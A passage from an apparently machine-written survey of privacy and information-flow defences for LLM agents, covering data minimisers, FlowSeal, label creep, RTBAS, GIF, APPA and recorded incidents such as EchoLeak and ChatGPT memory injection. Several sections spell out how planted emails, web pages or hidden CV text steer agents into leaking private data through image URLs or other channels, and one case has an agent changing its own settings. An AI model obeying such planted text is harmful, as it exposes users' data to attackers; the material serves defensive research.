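Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented people with 26 facts each, in eight tasks. For each task, the model Gemini Ultra labelled which facts were appropriate to share. The privacy score is the share of questions about inappropriate facts where the agent protected the fact, and utility is the share of questions about appropriate facts that it answered correctly. They compared the design with an ordinary agent that had all the facts and was instructed to guard them. The attacks added a false account of the situation to the question.

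The table gives results for multiple-choice questions on an easier subset of 20 facts and six tasks.

| Model | Design | Utility, no attack | Privacy, no attack | Privacy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | ordinary | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | ordinary | 74.1% | 95.7% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Pro | AirGapAgent | 65.5% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
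| GPT-4 | ordinary | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | ordinary | 87.1% | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| Mistral Large | AirGapAgent | 83.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

Without an attack, the instructions worked almost as well as withholding the data, but a single deceptive question was enough to make them stop working. Gemini Ultra's scores are somewhat inflated because the labels came from the same model.

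With free-form answers on the full set of facts and tasks, AirGapAgent's privacy score under attack was 84%, compared with 31% for the ordinary agent. The 84% score probably understates AirGapAgent's protection, because any answer other than a refusal counted as a failure. For example, the minimiser withheld information about pets every time it should have, yet the score for pets was only 30%, so the agent must often have guessed or invented an answer.

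By a more direct measure, when the minimiser should have withheld a fact, it did so 90% of the time on average. It always withheld social security numbers but withheld the user's age only half the time.

The minimiser also depends on a precise request. When Bagdasarian and colleagues told it only the general area, such as health care, it withheld 57% of the private facts instead of 90%. The privacy score fell from 97% to 69% without any attack.

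The design assumes that the user's stored data is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a profile of facts about her, but a mailbox contains text written by strangers, which could influence the minimiser. An agent that minimises mail would also need one of the defences against untrusted text.

Later work suggests that there is a lot of unnecessary data to remove, but that models are poor at identifying it. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of a user's prompt that still produced a useful answer. GPT-5 could still answer usefully with 85.7% redaction. When asked to predict the least revealing usable version directly, models shared too much because they tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them. The study used chatbot prompts, but a minimiser for an agent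 has to make the same prediction.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, since the screen may show login codes or private notifications. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on the user's device that scores each screen element for sensitivity and relevance to the task. The program removes sensitive elements the task does not need before the rest goes to a remote model. In tests on web pages, this substantially reduced leakage and preserved the controls the agent needed.

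*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) still counts two problems as open: how to determine what data a request in ordinary language requires, and how to limit an agent's tools when nobody knows at the start what data it will need.

### Leaving credentials with a separate component

Passwords and access keys are easier to withhold than other secrets, because the agent needs the operation they permit and not the text itself. For instance, a coding agent that needs a key to upload software could ask another program that holds the key to do the upload.

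Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. MiniScope forwards an agent's requests during a session without revealing reusable credentials to the agent. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation.

An attacker who controls such an agent cannot obtain the key or use it elsewhere, but may still misuse the operation. If the mail assistant never receives the mailbox password but an intermediary sends whatever message the assistant proposes, an email prompted by the attacker still goes out. SUDP's approval step ties the credential to one described operation, which makes this misuse harder if the user notices a wrong recipient in the description.

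### When the agent needs the private data

Some tasks require private data in the agent's context. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) ask in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* whether a model can protect such data if it must both interpret an outsider's requests and decide whether its own actions disclose anything.

In one scenario, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily tries to obtain it. The strongest existing defences were instructions that an automated search had refined against simulated attackers. One told the agent that whenever it received a request for information, it must check the sender's identity, ask Mark for consent, and wait for his reply. The attacks from that earlier work obtained only 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items.

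Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that do not look like requests for information. They also built FlowSeal, which controls the flow outside the model:

1. The system registers private records with their owners and the people who may receive them.
2. It tracks which records may have influenced what the agent produces.
3. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It lets through calls to trusted recipients and blocks those to recipients on a blacklist.
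4. For any other recipient without authorisation for the tracked records, a separate model compares the proposed output with those records and answers only that it is safe or blocked.

The main agent model was DeepSeek-V3.2. Each attack ran three times on 105 scenarios, and the table gives the share of private items that leaked.

| Route by which the data left | Consent procedure in the instructions | FlowSeal |
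|---|---|---|
| The agent's contribution to a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| The agent's choice of entries to delete from a shared page | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| A different channel from the one the request came through | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's text gives 38.5% for the last attack under the consent procedure, which makes little difference to the comparison. The first attack produced similar results with two other agent models. With GPT-4.1-mini, 59.2% of items leaked under the consent procedure and 1.9% with FlowSeal, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 61.9% and 0.6%. All three models are much less capable than the best models of 2026, which might recognise more of these attacks.

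The consent procedure failed because the model decided when to start it. An agent that treats the task as editing a page does not recognise a request for information, so it never checks the sender or asks for consent. Stricter instructions did not solve this. An earlier, simpler version of the procedure leaked more under the old attacks but less under the new ones (31.8% instead of 52.2% under the first new attack). FlowSeal starts its check whenever the agent calls a tool that writes or shares, however the agent interprets the task.

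Shim and colleagues removed parts of FlowSeal to measure their effects on the first attack. Leakage rose from 0.5% to 28.4% without the interceptor, but only to 8.8% without the instructions that explain the system to the agent. When they replaced the separate model's verdict with "safe" every time, 24.9% of items leaked, and when they replaced it with "blocked", the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. FlowSeal depends on these verdicts, so the proof that accompanies it makes an exception for the model's errors.

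FlowSeal completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent procedure, but these tasks did not require private data. In another test, the data's owner was ready to consent and sharing was the right outcome. FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the items, while the instruction-based defences in that test shared 61% or more. FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often, so some of its low leakage may reflect a general reluctance to share.

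In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the second attack obtained 34.7% of items from an agent with an advisory privacy checker and none from an agent with FlowSeal. But the test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased ones, and Shim and colleagues say that paraphrase is the separate model's main weakness.

They also exclude prompt injection from their threat model and did not test Fides. They write that the language model enforces Fides's policies, but in Costa and colleagues' design, the application checks the labels before each call. The experiment is therefore good evidence against leaving the decision to the model, but it does not show that FlowSeal is better than other systems that enforce rules in code.

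### What permitted data reveals

An agent can sometimes work out a secret from data it is allowed to see. *AC4A* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's. If one of this week's events is marked "weekly", the agent learns about an event next week. Access control has worked correctly, because the label belongs to an entry the agent is allowed to read. The calendar application could remove such labels, but then the agent could not tell the user which of her meetings recur.

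Bagdasarian and colleagues found the same problem with email addresses. An address often contains a first and last name, and a model can guess the user's gender or ethnicity from these. A minimiser that checks each fact separately may miss this, so it would also have to check what the selected facts reveal together.

### Missing data

Withholding more data makes it more likely that the agent lacks something it needs. AirGapAgent's utility with Gemini Ultra was 10 points lower than the ordinary agent's, even when the outside party was honest. A doctor's office, for example, might have a good reason to ask about habits that the user did not mention in her request.

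If the agent refers the question to the user, she can supply the missing fact, but a dishonest outsider also gets a chance to deceive her instead of the agent. Like PFI's alerts, referral protects her only if she judges each request carefully.

### Readers with fewer rights than the user

Filtering data by the user's access rights is not enough when other people can read the agent's answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) relays a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer uses her own credentials to connect an agent to a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent consults salary schedules that the officer is allowed to read and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the channel.

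Kolhe recommends limiting the agent's access to data that every member of the channel may read, before it retrieves anything. This applies the intersection of readers that Costa and colleagues use for labels, but before the data enters the context. The salary schedules would then never reach the agent. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access-management software, and presents an architecture without test results.

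The rule becomes more restrictive as a channel grows, because one new member with few rights can prevent the agent from answering questions that everyone else may ask. It also depends on an accurate record of each person's rights. A check at retrieval time does not cover people who join later and read the old messages.

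## Simulations and cost measurements: how much useful work is lost

Label creep is the build-up of restrictive labels as an agent reads. It does little harm when the agent writes one message, but it can block much of the work in a longer task.

### Label creep in a five-step task

Suppose a manager asks the mail assistant to prepare for a contractor's visit. The assistant must check the contractor's pay in a note that only the manager and the personnel department may read, then make four routine arrangements. It works in a single context, and the policy lets text go only to permitted readers.

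| Step | Action | Who receives the text | Does the text need the pay figure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the personnel note | nobody new | – | allowed |
| 2 | Search a public website for train times | the website's owner | no | blocked |
| 3 | Email the contractor to confirm Thursday | the contractor | no | blocked |
| 4 | Ask reception for a room | reception | no | blocked |
| 5 | Announce the visit in the team's channel | the team | no | blocked |

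After step 1, everything the model writes has the label {manager, personnel}, so the application refuses the four later calls although none of them mentions pay. If the assistant had read the note last, the application would have allowed all five steps. But a planner can't always postpone a sensitive read. If the contractor's pay determines whether the visit happens, for example, the assistant has to read the note first.

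Under the rule for consequential actions, one stranger's email near the start of a task can likewise block every later booking or payment.

### Dividing the work among several agents

A separate agent could read the personnel note. Its context would take on the strict label, and the agents making the other arrangements could carry on. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much such arrangements help. Their simulation has no language model. It represents the agents as points in a network, joined by the links through which they can communicate, and runs as follows:

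1. A program generates a task of 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of earlier ones, and distributes the calls among the agents.
2. It marks some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call has a sensitive label from then on.
3. When a call needs a result that another agent holds, the result travels by the shortest route through the network. Every agent that forwards it takes on its label.
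4. Nothing ever relaxes a label.

Gregory and colleagues used 1,000 such tasks in most of their experiments and varied the order of the calls. They estimated the loss of useful work as

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one}}{\text{all calls}}$$

For the contractor's visit, this would be 5/5 if the assistant read the note first and 1/5 if it read the note last.

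The layout of the network affected the loss because every intermediary picks up labels. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the loss was lowest in a network with direct links wherever the task needed them and in a full mesh, which links every pair of agents. It was about 3 percentage points higher in a ring, 4 points higher in a hierarchy, and 5 points higher in a star, where all messages pass through a central agent.

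A network's density is the share of possible links that it has. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, so denser networks almost always lost less. Loss also rose with average route length (correlation 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive). These correlations are based on how nine small networks rank and don't measure the size of the differences, which were only a few points in the example above.

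More links also mean more traffic to check. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a random network with 70% fewer links than a mesh can perform nearly as well. That figure is the expected saving when each possible link has a 30% chance of existing, before they discard networks that leave an agent unconnected. The five-agent network they generated this way had a density of 0.7, which is only 30% fewer links than a mesh, so its good result is weak evidence for sparse networks.

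Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 lowered the loss, since each additional context is another compartment. In a mesh, however, this also raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as one agent for all banking, lowered the loss in every network. It helped most in networks that already had the direct links they needed.

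The measure of loss overstates the damage because it counts labels rather than blocked calls or failed tasks. A sensitive label does no harm if the next call only reads a file or writes to somebody who is allowed to know the secret. The measure also includes the sensitive calls themselves, so with 10 sensitive calls out of 20, the loss is at least 50% before any label has spread. The simulation may also overstate the benefit of dividing work among agents, because simulated agents never misunderstand each other, whereas real ones might fail more tasks when they have to pass work to each other. It is useful for comparing layouts, but it doesn't estimate how much work an operator would lose. Tests with real models are still better evidence of that, such as those in which Fides with its checks completed 23 or 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

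Even the ideal network lost some work in the simulation, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to relax labels.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

The email to the contractor would have been the same if the assistant had never seen the personnel note. Permissive propagation, a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, uses this idea to narrow labels. It regenerates a response from subsets of the inputs, looks for a small subset that still gives a similar response, and keeps only that subset's labels.

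The search takes a lot of computation. Ten messages have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, and an agent may have read far more. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *RTBAS* that even the optimised version, which searches over labels instead of messages, needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six levels. They are promoting a rival method, which could bias their estimate, but the figure follows directly from the number of label combinations ($2^4$ to $2^6$).

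Permissive propagation also gives up the cautious assumption that every input influenced the response. Even if the response stays similar when a message is removed, that message may have determined a word or a recipient in the original. If the system drops the message's label and sends the original response, this influence goes unrecorded.

RTBAS avoids that gap by removing the supposedly irrelevant text before the model writes anything. It handles each step of a task like this:

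1. A component called a screener reads the labelled history and decides which passages matter for the next step.
2. The system joins the labels of those passages.
3. It masks every passage whose label is not covered by the result, and the model proposes its next call from what remains.
4. If the policy permits a call with that label, the system runs it. Otherwise it asks the user.

When the assistant writes to the contractor, the screener should mark the personnel note as irrelevant. RTBAS then masks the note and sends the email without requesting confirmation. The note stays in the full history, so the system can show it again if a later step needs it.

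Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses a language model as a judge. The second measures attention, roughly how heavily a model draws on each earlier token as it writes, and passes the scores to a small neural network, which classified 81% of its test examples correctly.

The RTBAS evaluation used GPT-4o on AgentDojo's original 629 attack cases. It did not simulate a user, so the system skipped each call that it would have asked the user about.

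| | Judge | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of utility without attacks | 10% | 7.4% |
| Loss of utility under attack | less than 1% | 3% |
| Slack tasks completed without attacks | 22% | 33% |
| Average tokens per banking task (2,710 without RTBAS) | 5,852 | 5,049 |

RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. The paper's abstract reports a 2% utility loss, but that figure comes from tests under attack, in which the unprotected agent also fails some tasks because attackers divert it. The loss without attacks better measures what a user would give up in ordinary use. The averages also combine very different results across environments. Agents with RTBAS completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent in the travel and workspace environments, but did badly in Slack, where many tasks require acting on text from untrusted websites.

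In one workspace case, RTBAS did not track a possible injection because it was in text the user had written, which carried a trusted label.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a mistaken screener can harm usefulness but not security. If it marks too much text as relevant, the user gets unnecessary questions, and if it marks too little, the model lacks information it needs. They are largely right, because the model never sees text more restricted than the label on its output. But the screener reads everything, including secrets and text from strangers, and its choice of label affects what the model sees and whether a call runs. With four possible labels, that choice can carry up to two bits of information at each step. Like explicit secrecy, RTBAS therefore controls the content of calls better than it controls what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions.

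### Measuring influence inside the model

Attention is a rough guide to influence, because a model can attend to a passage that makes no difference to its answer. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence directly. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, measures how much the probabilities of the model's next token would shift after a slight change to a passage's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens.

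They express this influence as mutual information, the amount that one random quantity reveals about another. Let $U$ be a small random change to the passage, with variance $\tau$ in each direction, and let $Y$ be the next token. A matrix $M$ records how strongly each direction of change moves the probabilities. Štorek and colleagues prove that

$$I(U;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M) + o(\tau)$$

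The first term on the right is the GIF score. The second is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the changes become smaller. Calculating $M$ in full would be far too slow for a large model, so the software estimates the sum of its diagonal entries, which is enough to rank passages by influence.

In one example, an agent screens a CV that contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys it. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. An operator could block the recommendation based on these figures, since an applicant's text should not outweigh the criteria.

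The guarantee applies only to very small changes around one particular prompt, whereas removing a planted instruction or replacing one secret with another is a large change. Changing a passage's words can have a considerable effect even if moving its embeddings slightly has almost none. The 82 bits therefore measure local sensitivity, and a low score does not prove that a secret didn't leak.

Štorek and colleagues tested the ranking on runs by six open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download. They used two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and AgentDAM, which tests for privacy leaks in web browsing. They knew in advance which tokens belonged to an attack or to private data. For each tool call, they counted how many of the most influential tokens were among these, and used the counts to separate runs with a violation from runs without one.

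The table gives the average probability that a run with a violation scored higher than a run without one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The comparison is with the paper's own reimplementation of the attention method from RTBAS.

| Benchmark | GIF, top 5 tokens | Attention, top 5 tokens | GIF, top 50 tokens | Attention, top 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
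| MSB | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF did better on each benchmark, but privacy leaks were much harder to detect than injections. GIF also found some influence that AgentDojo's own checks had missed. In one case, an agent received a planted instruction to forward a particular email to the attacker's address, but sent a different text there. AgentDojo recorded a failed attack, while GIF traced 31% of the influence on the recipient's address to the planted text.

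Influence alone does not show harm, because an honest invoice should influence a payment. Štorek and colleagues therefore gave a language model the one to three most influential passages and had it allow or refuse each call. It performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as the same model reading the whole run, and the version with one passage used 27% to 37% as many tokens on the two injection benchmarks. However, a model that reads the suspicious text still makes the final decision, and the proof does not cover that decision.

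GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which most commercial developers do not give their customers, but a small substitute model may be enough. When Qwen 3 0.6B analysed AgentDojo runs by two larger models, one about 200 times its size, the combined accuracy score for detection changed by at most 0.7 points.

These tests show that GIF can find influential text using fewer resources than a large model. None of them measured how many tasks an agent completes when a policy uses GIF's scores, so they don't show how much of the work lost to label creep GIF would recover.

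### Permitted ways to continue after a block

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep the strict labels and study what an agent can do after a policy stops it. They prove that when a label is too restrictive for a call, reading more never helps, because each new item leaves the label unchanged or makes it stricter. Unless the agent has some other way forward, it has to abandon that part of the task.

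When APPA blocks a call, it searches for the exits that the operator's policy allows and lists them for the agent:

- It can complete a missing prerequisite, such as recording a legal review before sending a contract.
- It can request a ruling from an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The ruling covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged.
- It can have an approved program clean the data, for example by removing personal details.
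- It can do the sensitive reading in a temporary branch, so that the main context never takes on the label.

The assistant could use a branch for the contractor's visit. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label, reads the personnel note and reports whether the pay is within budget. If the operator has declared that this yes or no may leave the branch with a less restrictive label, the main agent can still send the other messages. Otherwise, the answer has the same permitted readers as the note.

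APPA fixes the format of such an answer before the branch reads anything. For example, a branch that reads a public complaint might return only a ticket number, a severity and the name of a component. As with the restricted answers in Fides, the severity may still be false, and Kravchenko and colleagues leave the operator to decide whether to trust it.

The software checks both the agent's label before a call and the label the call would produce. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checked only the first label would allow this, because the agent has not read anything confidential yet.

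### APPA's results and the meaning of zero

Kravchenko and colleagues used two sets of tasks. AgentThreatBench is an existing benchmark with 24 tasks about corrupted memory, hijacked agents and stolen data. Bench-Corp is their own set of 20 office scenarios, written to exercise the mechanisms in APPA. They left out AgentDojo because GPT-5.6 Luna had obeyed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected trials in its workspace environment, so even a defence that did nothing would have recorded zero successful attacks there.

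The tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all from 2026. In half of the runs, the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions in the material it read. This makes the attacks more successful than they would normally be, which is sensible when testing checks that should hold even when the model fails.

APPA's utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. No attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes. The following averages combine all three models and both prompts.

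| Benchmark | Utility without enforcement | Utility with APPA | Attack success without enforcement | Attack success with APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 90.0% | 70.8% | 32.6% | 0 of 720 |
| Bench-Corp | 91.0% | 89.2% | 32.8% | 0 of 600 |

Security reduced utility by less than 2 percentage points on the tasks written for APPA, but by about 19 on the independent benchmark, AgentThreatBench. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because three memory tasks require an exact phrase that APPA's fixed answer formats often left out. These tasks account for about two fifths of APPA's failures on the benchmark. The gap still suggests that a policy has to fit the work closely to allow recovery without much loss of utility.

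The exits explain most of APPA's success on Bench-Corp. With GPT-5.6 Luna, utility fell from 88% to 56.5% without the branches, and to 35% with the branches but without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case.

Fides did much worse on Bench-Corp, with utility between 36% and 46% and attack success between 26% and 35%. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Fides policies themselves, and they acknowledge that these policies did not express several of the rules Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a document only once. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully configured Fides could perform.

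As with the 720 runs of Claude Code, zero successes only put a limit on the true rate. If each episode had the same probability $p$ of a successful attack and the episodes were independent, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence would satisfy

$$(1-p)^{1320} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1320} \approx 0.0023$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.23%, or roughly two successes in every thousand such attacks.

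The episodes were not independent, however, because they repeated only 44 task designs with different models, prompts and random variation. If every repetition of a design had the same outcome, there would be only 44 independent observations, and the limit would rise to about 6.6%. The right limit is probably between the two. Neither limit applies to attacks that differ from those in the test, or to an operator who writes a worse policy.

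APPA's guarantee also has explicit exceptions. An authority can approve a bad call, and an approved cleaning program can miss a secret. Kravchenko and colleagues promise only that someone's recorded authority covers each exception and that the model cannot extend that authority.

### Counting what the user has to approve

A system that asks the user whenever it is unsure can complete nearly every task if she says yes, but measures of utility don't count the burden of answering. Zhong and colleagues cite OpenAI's custom GPTs, which at the time asked for confirmation before every tool call. They warn of approval fatigue, in which users who face constant requests approve them without thinking or stop using the system.

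RTBAS was tested on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks in which the agent held private data that it sometimes needed to disclose. Asking the user every time led to an unnecessary question in 11 tasks. RTBAS asked unnecessarily in 3 tasks with the judge and in 6 with the attention screener. Each version also failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have. These failures don't necessarily leak data, because RTBAS masks it instead, but they can spoil the task.

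Utility in this test depended heavily on the user's answers:

| System | Tasks completed if the user refuses every request | Tasks completed if she approves every request |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 35% | 35% |
| Ask every time | 0% | 83% |
| RTBAS, judge | 40% | 83% |
| RTBAS, attention | 43% | 75% |

The paper also gives 91% for asking every time, so the 83% is uncertain. If the user approves everything, RTBAS with the judge completes no more tasks than asking every time. It can, however, finish 40% of the tasks without her approval. Hiding all private data achieves 35%, so most of RTBAS's usefulness in this test still depends on the user's approval.

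Her approval also means more if the request lists the private data that the call would disclose. She might agree to disclose a card number to book a flight, but not a social security number. The judge identified exactly the right categories of private data for 70% of calls. The attention screener did so for 57%, which was no better than assuming that every call discloses everything.

Autonomy is a measure that makes the cost of approvals visible:

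$$\text{autonomy} = \frac{\text{consequential actions completed safely without human approval}}{\text{all consequential actions}}$$

Flow control can lower task completion while raising autonomy, the share of required actions that run without human approval. Suppose a set of tasks requires 20 payments and messages. An unprotected agent might complete all 20, while an agent with flow control completes 18. No check outside the model can establish whether the unprotected agent's actions are safe, so a cautious operator has to require approval for all 20, and that agent's autonomy is zero. If the labels show that 12 of the second agent's actions comply with the policy, those 12 can run unattended, and its autonomy is 60%.

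A planner can also try to raise this figure. Kravchenko and colleagues describe Prudentia, a successor to Fides that shows the model the labels and the policy so that it can plan around them. The model can then choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking for approval. In the contractor's visit, such a planner might leave the personnel note until last, because reading it first would require four approvals.

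The measure has two weaknesses. "Safely" means in accordance with the policy, so an operator can raise autonomy by writing a looser policy. Under a policy that checks only the choice of tool, a payment to an attacker's account number would count as safe. The result also depends on which actions the denominator includes. If it includes only attempted actions, an agent that abandons every difficult task can score 100%.

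## Deployed systems: recorded compromises and the first flow controls

The experiments so far used simulated mailboxes, banks and offices. Reports about real products are harder to compare because writers use "attack" for events of very different severity. An attempt means somebody planted text where an agent might read it, but nobody knows whether an agent obeyed. A demonstration means a researcher made a real product misbehave, usually on their own account, and told the developer. Confirmed harm means somebody outside the test lost data, money or control of a system. Most published cases are demonstrations.

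### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their organisation's documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells AI security software, found that an outsider could extract private data from it by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of the discovery.

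Copilot could search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Only employees could put questions to it, but anybody could write to an employee. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email to an employee, who doesn't have to click on anything.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search finds the attacker's email and adds it to the model's context along with internal material.
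3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes private information from its context into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser requests the image automatically. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the address on the browser's behalf and so delivers the information to the attacker's server.

Anything in the context could leak in this way, including earlier messages in the conversation and documents that Copilot had retrieved.

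Four safeguards failed. A detector for planted instructions let the email through, and a filter that removes outside links from answers missed the image. The browser let the page load images only from listed hosts, but the Teams service was on the list. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the attacker could make it omit the email from them. None of the four tracked whether an outsider's text had been combined with private data.

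The data left through the answer, without any call to a tool that sends messages. Costa and colleagues do not count an answer to the user as an action with consequences. EchoLeak shows that this is unsafe when an application turns part of an answer into a network request, because the answer then also sends a message outside. Microsoft now suggests that label policies treat links to hosts without explicit approval as public channels. That would not have been enough here, because the first host was approved and passed the data on. A label check would have stopped the leak only if its policy had accounted for where the Teams service could send a request.

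Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to act for it, another instance of the confused deputy problem.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Ravia doesn't describe the patch, so it is unclear whether Microsoft closed this particular exit or limited what outside email can influence. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes it as the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. The product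 was in real use, but by Microsoft's account the exploit was only demonstrated and had no victims. Outsiders can't easily check that account because Microsoft runs the service.

In 2026, after the repair, Microsoft recorded another flaw in the same product. The flaw, which Microsoft classed as command injection, let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft had fixed it before publishing the record.

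### Instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT can save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he used this feature in 2024 to attack the ChatGPT app for macOS.

The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contained planted instructions. ChatGPT had permission to save memories, and the app would load images from any server. The planted text made ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory. From then on, the app sent Rehberger's server everything the user typed and every reply ChatGPT gave, in the address of an invisible image. This continued in new conversations unrelated to the original page or document.

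ChatGPT used the memory as though it were the user's own preference. Labels on stored data, as in the rules of Costa and colleagues, would have kept it marked as untrusted when the application loaded it a month later.

OpenAI's fixes focused on stopping data from leaving. Rehberger reported leaks through image URLs in April 2023, and in December OpenAI introduced a URL check, which at first protected only the web version. In May 2024, he reported that web pages could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He demonstrated the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September.

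After the fix, a web page could still make ChatGPT save a memory. An attacker could therefore use an instruction planted this way to send data out through any route that somebody found later. Rehberger soon found several ways round the address check, and Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that he sent them to OpenAI in October 2024. By the time he published that post, an attacker could also obtain past conversations.

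### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. To support this, it analyses eleven attacks on agents and tools from 2024 and 2025 and marks which of five security principles failed in each. The table below shows where information entered, what happened next, and whether the paper's summary marks excess privilege, meaning that the agent had more permissions than its task required.

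| Case | What the agent read | Result | Excess privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | a message | private data left in a link that the user clicked | yes |
| Devin, exposed ports | a web page | the agent's files became accessible from the internet | yes |
| Devin, secrets | a web page | stored secrets went to an outside server | yes |
| Cursor | a ticket in a project tracker | secrets left the developer's computer | yes |
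| Claude Code | a file of code | access keys left in a network name lookup | yes |
| AI ClickFix | a web page | an agent operating a screen ran the attacker's command | yes |
| ChatGPT memory | a web page or document | conversations left in image addresses | no |
| Amp | planted instructions | the agent changed its own settings and ran the attacker's code | no |
| DeepSeek | an uploaded file | the user's login token left through the browser | no |
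| Terminal DiLLMa | planted instructions | the tool's output took control of the user's terminal | no |
| ChatGPT Operator | an issue on GitHub | personal data went from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | no |

The summary lists all eleven cases as failures of secure information flow and six as cases of excess privilege. The other three principles appear in two or three cases each. The discussion of the individual cases also lists excess privilege in the ChatGPT memory case, which would make seven rather than six.

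This supports the idea that limits on permissions leave a gap, but "eleven out of eleven" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers chose the cases, and ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's blog, which one of the paper's authors lists as an affiliation. A collection of prompt injections will consist almost entirely of bad information flow, because the attack works only if untrusted text influences an action. The paper also applies the principle more broadly than it defines it. Its definition concerns secrets that reach the wrong place, but in the AI ClickFix case the harm was that the agent ran a command.

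The count for excess privilege also depends on judgement. Operator was logged in to the user's other accounts while it investigated a GitHub issue, which was arguably more access than the task required. In a clearer example, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. A stricter list of commands would have fixed this, and so would a rule that secrets may not reach an outside server by any route.

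Nobody reran the eleven attacks against agents with flow control. The paper argues that its principles could have prevented them, but says that in several cases the necessary mechanism is still an open research problem.

### Two penetration tests

In a penetration test, the owner of a system lets specialists try to break into it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. They wanted to know whether products that had gone through a company's internal reviews were any safer than open-source agents.

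The first product was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs in software stored on GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories and discuss problems in threads called issues. When a developer added a special tag to an issue, the assistant read the issue and its comments, examined a copy of the repository, and proposed a fix. It could browse files and run commands from an approved list.

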